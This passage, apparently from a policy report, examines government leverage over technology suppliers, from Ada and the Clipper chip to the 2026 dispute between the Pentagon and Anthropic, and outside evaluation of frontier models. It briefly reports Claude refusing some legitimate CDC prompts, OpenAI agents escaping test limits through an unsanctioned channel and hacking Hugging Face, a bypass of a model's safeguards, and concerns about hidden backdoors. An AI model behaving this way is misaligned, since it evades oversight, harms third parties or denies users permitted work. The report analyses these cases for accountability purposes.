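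The Ada requirement applied only to programs that contractors wrote for the Pentagon, so a company could use Ada for a missile and still write its commercial software in C. By the reasoning of the first section, complying should have cost little, and the Pentagon was nearly the only buyer of weapons software. Contractors wrote a good deal of avionics and missile software in Ada, and makers of civil aircraft and railway signals adopted it because its strict checks help catch mistakes.

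Elsewhere the rule worked badly. Most commercial programmers chose C and later C++, so universities taught these languages and companies made better and cheaper tools for them. Every Ada project had to find people and compilers in a much smaller market, and programme managers often asked for waivers. The Pentagon also wanted to save money by buying finished commercial products, which were almost never written in Ada.

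*Ada and Beyond*, a 1997 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended keeping the Pentagon's Ada requirement for warfighting software, where Ada had advantages and few commercial products existed. It recommended dropping the requirement where commercial software dominated. It also recommended that the Pentagon keep investing in Ada's tools, since the commercial market would not do so by itself. The Pentagon ended the requirement altogether in April 1997.

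The Pentagon's problem was the cost of its requirement, not firms' refusal to comply. Contractors could usually pass the extra cost on, so the Pentagon was paying for the difference between its own programming language and everyone else's, and that difference grew as the commercial market did. A requirement that affects only the government's version of a product costs a supplier's other customers little, but it can be very expensive for the government, which has to support a separate body of tools and skills.

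An earlier rule about programming languages had worked much better. In 1960 the Pentagon said it would not normally buy or lease a computer that could not run programs in COBOL, a new language for business data processing. The manufacturers supplied COBOL, and it was the standard for banks, insurers and payroll offices for decades. The government was a larger part of the computer market then than in the 1980s. But other customers also wanted what COBOL offered, which was programs that would still run if they switched to another make of computer.

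### The Clipper chip

The government's most ambitious attempt to create a civilian standard through a small purchase was in encryption. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls with a cipher designed by the National Security Agency. Two government agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip, and investigators with legal authority to tap a line could obtain both halves and listen to the call.

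AT&T had been preparing to sell a telephone encryption device that used an older cipher and had no built-in government access. It agreed to put Clipper into the device, and the government ordered about 9,000 of them. Officials hoped this first order would bring down the price, encourage other manufacturers and make Clipper the usual choice for private customers too. In February 1994 the government adopted the technology as a federal standard, which nobody outside government had to follow.

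At the launch price of about $1,200 each, the order was worth around $11 million, less than 0.02 per cent of AT&T's yearly sales. A very small customer therefore persuaded one of the largest companies in America to change a product. Besides money, the government could offer easier export for devices with Clipper than for others with strong encryption. The change affected a single device, and AT&T could offer versions with other ciphers.

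Businesses and civil liberties groups objected to a telephone with government eavesdropping built in, and foreign customers had even less reason to want one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own laboratories, showed that users could bypass the feature that identified each chip's key to investigators and still use the cipher. Few private customers bought the devices, and within about three years the administration had moved on to other proposals.

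Export controls had much more effect on encryption in the same period. Until the government relaxed the rules at the end of the 1990s, companies could not freely export products with strong encryption. Netscape, for instance, offered Americans a version of its web browser with strong encryption and the rest of the world a version with much weaker encryption. The government bought little of this software, so its influence did not come from its purchases.

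### Standards that a small buyer did establish

The month before it adopted the Clipper standard, the government issued another encryption standard, FIPS 140-1, and companies still follow its successors. The standard covers the cryptographic module, the part of a product that performs encryption. An independent laboratory tests the module, and the US standards agency, NIST, certifies it jointly with its Canadian counterpart. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must choose a validated module, and a 2002 law ended their power to waive this requirement. Many companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, have had modules validated.

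This is good evidence of a small buyer's leverage, because companies pay a laboratory and may wait a year or more for a certificate that has limited use outside government and a few regulated industries. If they repair a flaw, the new version may need further testing before it counts as validated, so agencies sometimes have to choose between an approved module and an up-to-date one. But a company can confine the work to one component, customers who do not care about validation can usually leave the approved mode switched off, and no outsider receives a key.

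Accessibility rules affect far more of a product. Congress strengthened section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act in 1998 to require federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and the standards took effect in 2001. For example, software must work with a keyboard alone and give screen readers the information they need. Large software companies now routinely publish reports on how far each product meets the standards. The accessibility improvements reach all their customers.

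Compliance is uneven. Companies write their own accessibility reports, agencies do not always check them, and government reviews have repeatedly found federal websites and documents that fall short. States, universities and European governments added to the federal pressure by adopting similar requirements. A company could satisfy all of them by making its software accessible once, so each buyer's small share of sales mattered less.

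The government won compliance even more easily on energy efficiency. The Environmental Protection Agency created the Energy Star label in 1992 for computers that used less power when idle. In April 1993 an executive order told federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met the standard. Most manufacturers adopted it within a few years. The feature cost little, saved every customer electricity and gave companies a label to advertise.

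The government has also obtained changes to its own copies of a commercial product. In the mid-2000s the Air Force worked with Microsoft on a standard configuration of Windows with stricter security settings, which did not require Microsoft to change what it sold to anyone else. The Air Force had made this easier by combining many separate software purchases into one large agreement. In 2007 the White House budget office told all agencies to adopt a similar configuration, and suppliers of other programs then had to make their software work under those settings.

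### Share or cost

| Case | Government's share | Demand | Copies affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits, 1962–65 | 100% falling to 72% | Reliable chips for missiles and spacecraft | Most of the industry's output | Industry supplied them at high prices |
| VHSIC, 1980–90 | Roughly a tenth at the start | Faster chips for weapons | Government's version | Companies built them with about $1 billion of public money |
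| Orange Book, C2 | Small | File permissions, activity records, clearing of old data | Every copy | Widely met, mostly after 1992 |
| Orange Book, B2 and above | Small | Mandatory controls and rigorous design | Usually a separate product | 15 of 76 evaluations; major companies withdrew |
| Ada, 1987–97 | Nearly all weapons software, little of the rest | Write programs in one language | Government's version | Common in weapons, often waived elsewhere, then dropped |
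| Clipper, 1993–96 | Under 0.02% of AT&T's sales | Let the state hold the keys | One device meant for everyone | AT&T agreed, but private customers did not buy |
| FIPS 140, since 1994 | Small | Independent tests of the encryption module | One component | Widely met |
| Section 508, since 2001 | Small | Software that disabled people can use | Every copy | Widely but unevenly met |
| Energy Star computers, since 1993 | Small | Lower power use when idle | Every copy | Met within a few years |
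| Windows settings, mid-2000s | Small | Stricter security configuration | Government's version | Met |

The government's share of sales does not explain these outcomes on its own. The Orange Book is the best test, because the same office made both cheap and expensive demands of the same companies in the same years. The government's share of the market was the same for both, yet companies met the cheaper C2 requirements and mostly abandoned the more expensive B2 ones. Clipper and FIPS 140-1 are a similar pair, since both were encryption standards that the federal government adopted in early 1994, when it was a small buyer. Customers accepted the tested modules that FIPS 140-1 required, but they did not accept Clipper because the government would hold a key.

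The cost of complying explains the differences better than the government's share of sales does. That cost seems to depend mostly on how far the government's wishes differ from those of other buyers, and on who pays for the difference. Whether a demand affects every copy of a product matters less than the first section might suggest. Energy Star and Section 508 changed products for everybody and succeeded, because other customers liked the change or hardly noticed it. Ada applied only to the government's programs and still became too expensive.

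The government's share of sales still limits how costly its demands can be. In 1963 it could ask chipmakers for almost anything, since they had hardly anyone else to sell to. By 1980 it could get a special chip only by paying for the development separately. As the share falls, fewer demands pass the test in the first section, and the cheap ones are those that still do. The "any lawful use" clause that OpenAI accepted for its classified service is cheap to meet, at least in engineering terms. A requirement to redesign every model around the government's needs would be closer to B2.

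Compliance with the inexpensive demands is weak evidence of leverage, because companies may have been planning the same changes anyway. Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added C2 features without the government, and computer makers might well have cut idle power use on their own. Compliance with FIPS 140 is stronger evidence, because few companies would otherwise pay for certificates that only their government and regulated customers need.

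These ten cases are also a small set, chosen partly because they are well known. A company that read a tender and quietly decided not to bid would not appear in the table. Only the chip market has a yearly series for the government's share, and that series is an industry average, which may hide firms that depended almost completely on the Pentagon. The cases come from different decades, and technology, enforcement and competition changed along with the government's share.

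The reasoning also risks being circular, because a demand may be judged expensive only because companies refused it. IBM's worry about slowing down RACF and Digital's judgement that there were too few customers are direct evidence of cost, but most of the other cases lack evidence this good. The cases show that a small buyer does not always fail, but not how much less often companies comply when the government's share falls from, say, 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

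## What exclusion and export controls achieved against Anthropic

The history of chips and encryption suggests that a customer as small as the Pentagon usually obtains only what a firm can easily give. In 2026 the US government turned to powers that did not depend on its purchases and used them against Anthropic twice. From February it tried to shut the company out of government work, and in June it restricted exports of two of the company's models. These episodes test whether such powers can make a firm give way and whether courts will allow their use.

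### The two uses in dispute

The first episode began with talks in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI portal. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction first and to let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

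Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended these two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later examined the emails. Amodei thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He presented both limits as judgements about the models, not about how the department ran its operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

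The Pentagon said it wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News. It objected to a supplier setting limits stricter than the law's. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them for permission whenever it needed an exception. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. A commander might still see little difference between such a policy and a role in operations, since permission by telephone can come too late.

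Two incidents became part of the government's case. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model instead of the government one. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

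### From the ultimatum to the ban

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" or face exclusion or the use of the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The President announced the government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help them during that time. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

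Other agencies restricted their use of Anthropic's models almost at once, which would not have happened if the Pentagon had only cancelled its own agreement. The General Services Administration suspended the models on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. Within a week, the Treasury had removed the models, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access, and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons had issued stop-work orders.

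Yet the negotiations continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the company's latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". It is unclear whether the ban had made Anthropic more flexible or the Pentagon had softened its demand because it still wanted Claude. The two sides did not reach an agreement.

The Pentagon seems to have won most of its concessions from Anthropic through ordinary bargaining. The court found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the talks had become public. The threats were meant to win the last two concessions, but the company refused both, even though the measures put far more revenue at risk than the contract was worth.

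### Why the district court ruled for Anthropic

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one for each designation law. The San Francisco case covered the President's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252, the narrower law. Judge Rita Lin suspended all three on 26 March. Michael responded on X that the ruling contained "dozens of factual errors" and came "during a time of conflict", Fox News reported.

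On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The most important claim concerned free speech. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If it does, the government must show that it would have done the same without the speech.

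Officials had made their motive easier to judge by publishing their reasons. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric". In the four-page memorandum that contained the government's entire security case, Michael attributed the increased risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lawfare had predicted that Hegseth's statements might doom the government's defence, and they accounted for much of the harm to that defence in San Francisco.

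The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term in silence. Lin was unconvinced because Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised its work and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. In his own memorandum, Michael described the earlier disagreement as "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation".

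Lin also relied on a later government filing, which argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that the company could not have escaped the measures by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. If she was right, the penalty was a poor way to obtain those terms, because a firm has no reason to give in if it will be punished anyway. But Anthropic could not have known this at the time, since Hegseth had presented acceptance as the way to avoid designation.

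The technical case for the designation had weakened by then. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but the government did not rebut evidence that the company cannot access a model once it is deployed. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Officials then argued that Anthropic might put something harmful into the replacement. This is a real risk because tests can miss hidden behaviour, but it applies to every developer.

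The government had also failed to follow the required procedure. Its rules required a risk assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence chief, and the law required a finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The record did not include any alternatives officials had considered, and the department conceded procedural errors. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government damaged its business. She described Hegseth's order to contractors as a "secondary boycott" that no statute authorised. But Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

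Part of the ruling separates two kinds of government power, much as g and h do in the first section's test. Courts allow the government more freedom to respond to a contractor's speech when it acts as a customer, for example by ending a contract. Lin held that the government had exercised sovereign power in its measures against Anthropic, so it could not claim that extra freedom. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient standard.

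### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

The second case, about the broader section 4713, went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation made under that section. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the Pentagon's purchase of AI during a war. The second designation therefore stayed in force while Lin's order blocked the first. In July Mayer Brown (2026) told contractors that agencies were directing them to comply with the second designation.

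On 25 September the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. The dispute centered on the part of section 4713 that covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product and thereby deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave "manipulate" and "deny" their neutral meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the definitions. "Manipulate" means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" means "to decline to grant or allow".

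On this reading, the company's motives don't matter. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but it was enough that the company shaped what Claude would and would not do. The same reading let him set aside the evidence that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model, since the company trains each new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". According to Reuters, the opinion warned that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail.

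Both courts thought Claude's behaviour was hard to predict, but they drew opposite conclusions. Lin reasoned that a weakness common to all such models could not justify singling out one company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested at the May hearing that unpredictability and a lack of trust in the vendor could together be sufficient grounds. Their argument has some force, because a buyer that cannot fully inspect a product has to rely more on its maker.

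The courts ruled differently partly because the two laws are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. But the wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed on free speech, since they applied the same constitutional right to much the same events. Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views.

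The scope of the two cases may have contributed. Lin reviewed the social media posts in which the President and Hegseth announced their measures, so their insults were central to her case. The D.C. Circuit reviewed Hegseth's formal determination of 3 March and said it owed the Pentagon more deference on national security.

That deference also affected the procedural claims. Hegseth had cited urgency to skip advance notice. The majority called any error harmless because Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March, replied, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June. On less intrusive measures, the majority thought Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

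Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" together with the verbs listed before it, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that the company's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

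Henderson's reading seems better. Every AI developer arranges and controls how its model operates, so the majority's definition of "manipulate" covers almost all of them. The law's other conditions could still protect a vendor, but not if courts accept a desire for a clean break as proof that no milder measure was available. The majority's best reply is that the text covers "any person" and that an honest refusal can leave troops without a system as surely as sabotage can.

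If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can threaten to exclude any company that refuses a contract term the Pentagon considers essential, even a company that hardly needs its money. As early as April, several trade associations warned in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the designation threatened other technology companies too. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the same case.

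### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises its four arguments. Anthropic argues that the majority's reading gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, and that Hegseth justified skipping advance notice with a single sentence about urgency. It also argues that an American company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do, and that the majority overlooked the department's own words when it found no retaliation.

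The Pentagon declined to comment, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. Morse bases this forecast on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The government is appealing Lin's March order in a different appeals court, which has paused that case while it waits for the D.C. Circuit to rule. Further appeals could take years. Until a court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under section 4713 but not under section 3252.

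### Losses that came through other customers

The Pentagon's spending was a minor part of what Anthropic stood to lose. Before Lin suspended the measures, more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company to express fear, confusion or doubt about being associated with it. Investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Defence contractors were reviewing how much they relied on Claude, and many were looking for ways to stop using it.

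Such caution is reasonable even if a customer thinks the legal risk is small. Suppose a contractor earns $50 million a year from the Pentagon and sees a 2 per cent chance that using Claude will lose it that business. Its expected loss is $1 million a year, so it should drop Claude unless Claude is worth at least that much more to it each year than the next-best model. Since several companies sell comparable models, many contractors would find switching cheaper than taking the risk. The competition that lets the Pentagon replace a supplier also makes it more effective to threaten that supplier through its other customers.

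A threat of this kind can influence companies even after it loses its legal basis. Government lawyers soon retreated from Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, and JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* told contractors that the ban had "no legal effect". Yet after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation covers only Pentagon work, so a contractor that eliminated the products entirely would go much further than the law required.

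Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers. By September, according to Reuters, it was saying that the designation had already cost it billions in business. Its total revenue still more than tripled between early 2026 and the third quarter.

This growth makes it hard to believe that the measures crippled the company, but it does not show that they were harmless. Anthropic might have grown faster without them, and the broadest measures were in force for only four weeks. The D.C. Circuit's description of the financial risk as "relatively contained" has proved fairly accurate, but those judges were considering one designation after Lin had blocked the rest. If no court had intervened, by the end of September contractors would have had six more months to remove Claude from their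 products.

The measures also caused problems for the government. It had to replace its leading AI supplier while using that supplier's model in a war, and it had to defend two lawsuits. The exclusion also complicated its access to Mythos, which several agencies wanted.

### The export order of June 2026

The second episode was much shorter. In a letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited a way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

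The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. According to David Sacks, the former White House adviser, Anthropic had refused to fix Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the weakness in the safeguards minor. The Commerce Department granted a partial exemption on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June.

If Sacks is right, the government would have accepted either a repair or a withdrawal, and it got a withdrawal immediately. The Pentagon had negotiated for months over two contract terms without getting them. The outcomes differed partly because Anthropic could lawfully refuse to sign a contract and let the government decide what to do next, whereas it needed a licence to keep exporting a model.

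The order's effect on the models is harder to judge. The department may have ended the order because Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards, or because it decided that the weakness was less serious than it first thought or that keeping the models offline was doing too much damage. Only the first explanation would mean that export control had changed a model's design. Even then, a company with Anthropic's stated aims might be willing to repair a safeguard anyway, so c, its cost of complying, would have been fairly low. The government would have learned little about whether it could force a change that the company opposed.

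A shutdown is expensive for a company that sells worldwide. Anthropic's published totals imply that it took in about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 brought in a tenth of that, and customers did not switch to older models, 18 days offline cost the company about $230 million in sales, more than the two-year ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The share could be much higher or lower, and some customers surely did switch.

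The order also hurt the government, though less visibly. It interrupted agencies' plans for Mythos and took both models away from American businesses that the government had no complaint against. It also gave foreign customers a reason to keep a second supplier, preferably one outside American control. If many do, Washington will have less influence over which models they use.

A rival developer limited its own release at the government's request. A request is the easiest form of influence for officials to use, since it needs no legal basis and causes no worldwide shutdown. The developer may have agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, or because it shared the government's concern. Officials would find it hard to tell which, as would outsiders trying to measure how much the June order achieved.

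### What the government obtained

| Measure | What officials wanted | What they got | What became of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act, 24 February | Claude without the two limits | Nothing from Anthropic | Officials apparently dropped it within three days |
| President's ban, 27 February | An end to federal use of Claude | Many agencies stopped within a week | The district court blocked it |
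| Hegseth's order to contractors, 27 February | Contractors to end all business with Anthropic | Some contractors began to leave | The district court blocked it |
| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Claude out of national security systems | The Pentagon began removing Claude | The district court set it aside |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain | Removal, largely complete by September | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; rehearing petition undecided on 20 November |
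| Export letter, 12 June | By Sacks's account, a repair or a withdrawal | Withdrawal at once, worldwide | The Commerce Department ended it after 18 days |

The government succeeded when it wanted Anthropic or its customers to stop doing something, but failed when it wanted the company to agree to something. The measures did far more damage than cancelling a contract could have, which partly supports the view that the state's real power lies outside its purchases. But they did not produce the two concessions the Pentagon had asked for, and the Pentagon got similar permissions from OpenAI and others instead.

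The exclusion may have worked as a warning to other suppliers, if that was the Pentagon's real aim by late February. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" on the day of the ban, and other vendors followed within weeks. But OpenAI had its own reasons to sign, and Hegseth had said before the ban that other vendors did not share Anthropic's concerns. If he was right, most of these companies would have agreed without the warning.

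Anthropic is also an unusual company to generalise from. It had told customers and staff that safety was the reason it existed, so giving in would have harmed it more than a firm with no such reputation. Its commercial sales were growing fast enough to absorb losses that might have ruined a smaller supplier, and it could afford to fight in two courts at once. A start-up with three defence contractors as customers might have signed on 24 February.

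The outcome also depended on how Hegseth and the President announced their measures, because their language gave Anthropic most of its evidence of retaliation. The administration might have won in both courts if it had written a neutrally worded memorandum about contract terms, recorded that it had considered milder measures, and given the company 30 days to reply. Lin's ruling therefore protects firms better when officials openly punish them for their views than when officials hide that aim and follow procedure.

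Cases like this become public only when a company refuses. If a developer changes a model after a private call from the Commerce Department, there is no lawsuit and probably no press report. Anthropic's resistance may therefore be the exception, and the government may be getting much more from other firms than is publicly known.

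## What a government can learn about a firm it does not fund

An official who has to ask a developer for information learns only what the developer chooses to share, whereas a Cold War inspector in an aircraft factory could examine the parts. The four views of leverage differ on how much of this direct knowledge a state can regain when it is a minor customer. People who trust contracts expect a buyer's right to test the product to be enough, while supporters of legislation want inspectors with legal powers. If the state depends on the firms, it probably also has to rely on what they report about themselves.

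Access to a company counts as oversight only if an outsider can find things the company would rather keep to itself, and someone with authority over it hears of them in time to act. The Pentagon's inspectors met both conditions because the department they worked for could refuse to accept the equipment.

### What 18 months of vetting covers

The vetting for Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance covered ownership, people and the protection of secrets, none of which concerns how Anthropic trains its models. If the company used secret data in training, the rules would cover the computers that held the data and the people who worked on them, but not what the model learned. Anthropic would have to report an engineer who lost a classified document, but it generally wouldn't have to report a commercial model that deceived its testers.

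Pentagon officials still had questions about Claude after the clearance. In the March 2026 memorandum that justified excluding Anthropic, Emil Michael warned that the department would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. His warning suggests that the 18 months of vetting had not covered the model's training.

Anthropic does not run or supervise the Pentagon's tests of each new Claude model. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, testers give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and with established baselines. The government's version of Claude also scores prompts for risk, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon therefore knows more than Anthropic about how Pentagon staff use Claude, but it gets each model only after Anthropic has finished making it. A clearance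 would give the state oversight of development only if reviewers could also read training and test records and suspend the clearance over what they found.

### Government tests before release

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has voluntary agreements with the major developers to evaluate their models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

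On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form but notes that it comes with extensive government procedures, including classified benchmarking by the National Security Agency. Secrecy keeps developers from training their models on the test questions, but it also means that no one outside the government can judge whether it tested for the right things.

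The industry helped weaken the order. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that the review period shrank from 90 days to 30. Developers may decline to take part, although the law firm Steptoe notes that participation comes with incentives. The Commerce Department's export letter to Anthropic, sent ten days after the signing, may have made declining harder.

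For about 15 months the government could also require firms to report to it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created this duty under the Defense Production Act but provided no inspectors to check the reports. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

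Britain gets similar access to models, although it is a small customer. In a written answer on 3 December 2026, Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told an MP that the UK's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). He did not name the models or say what the institute had found. The institute's access appears to depend on the companies' consent. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient and what duty the companies had to report serious incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

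Onwurah was writing about an incident in July, when several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That is a serious objection to any arrangement that begins 30 days before release, because by then a company may have been using the model internally for months.

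Even for finished models, testing is oversight only if a bad result can delay or change a release against the developer's wishes. The joint testing of Fable 5 before its launch did not even settle whether the model was safe to sell.

### METR inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators have recently seen more of the companies' internal work than government testers are known to have. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a six-member team from METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require some redactions.

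METR had already begun studying in August how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

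The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The evaluators also saw a private version, which a government reading only the company's publications would have missed. In it, Anthropic added that it might plausibly have passed that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

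The public got these conclusions without most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators had found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers go faster. The terms had been stricter for an earlier METR review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the right to block that review's publication altogether, but it redacted nothing. Those reviewers had worked only from the internal risk report, so they had much less to reveal. Deeper access can produce a better-founded judgement that outsiders are less able to check.

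A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted text. The company's head for the UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public, but not from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Commons committees can formally call for papers, but they have no ready way to enforce this against an American company.

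### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators in September. The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. It covers four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
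- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

METR examines training more closely than a clearance review or a test of a finished model does. Its staff can sample versions of the model saved during training, read records of its attempts and choose what to look for, but only within the run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to.

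Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on every request for further access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and controls the rest of its report, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the published terms do not mention sending it to any government. Transluce writes that the arrangement is "not comparable" to an employee's access.

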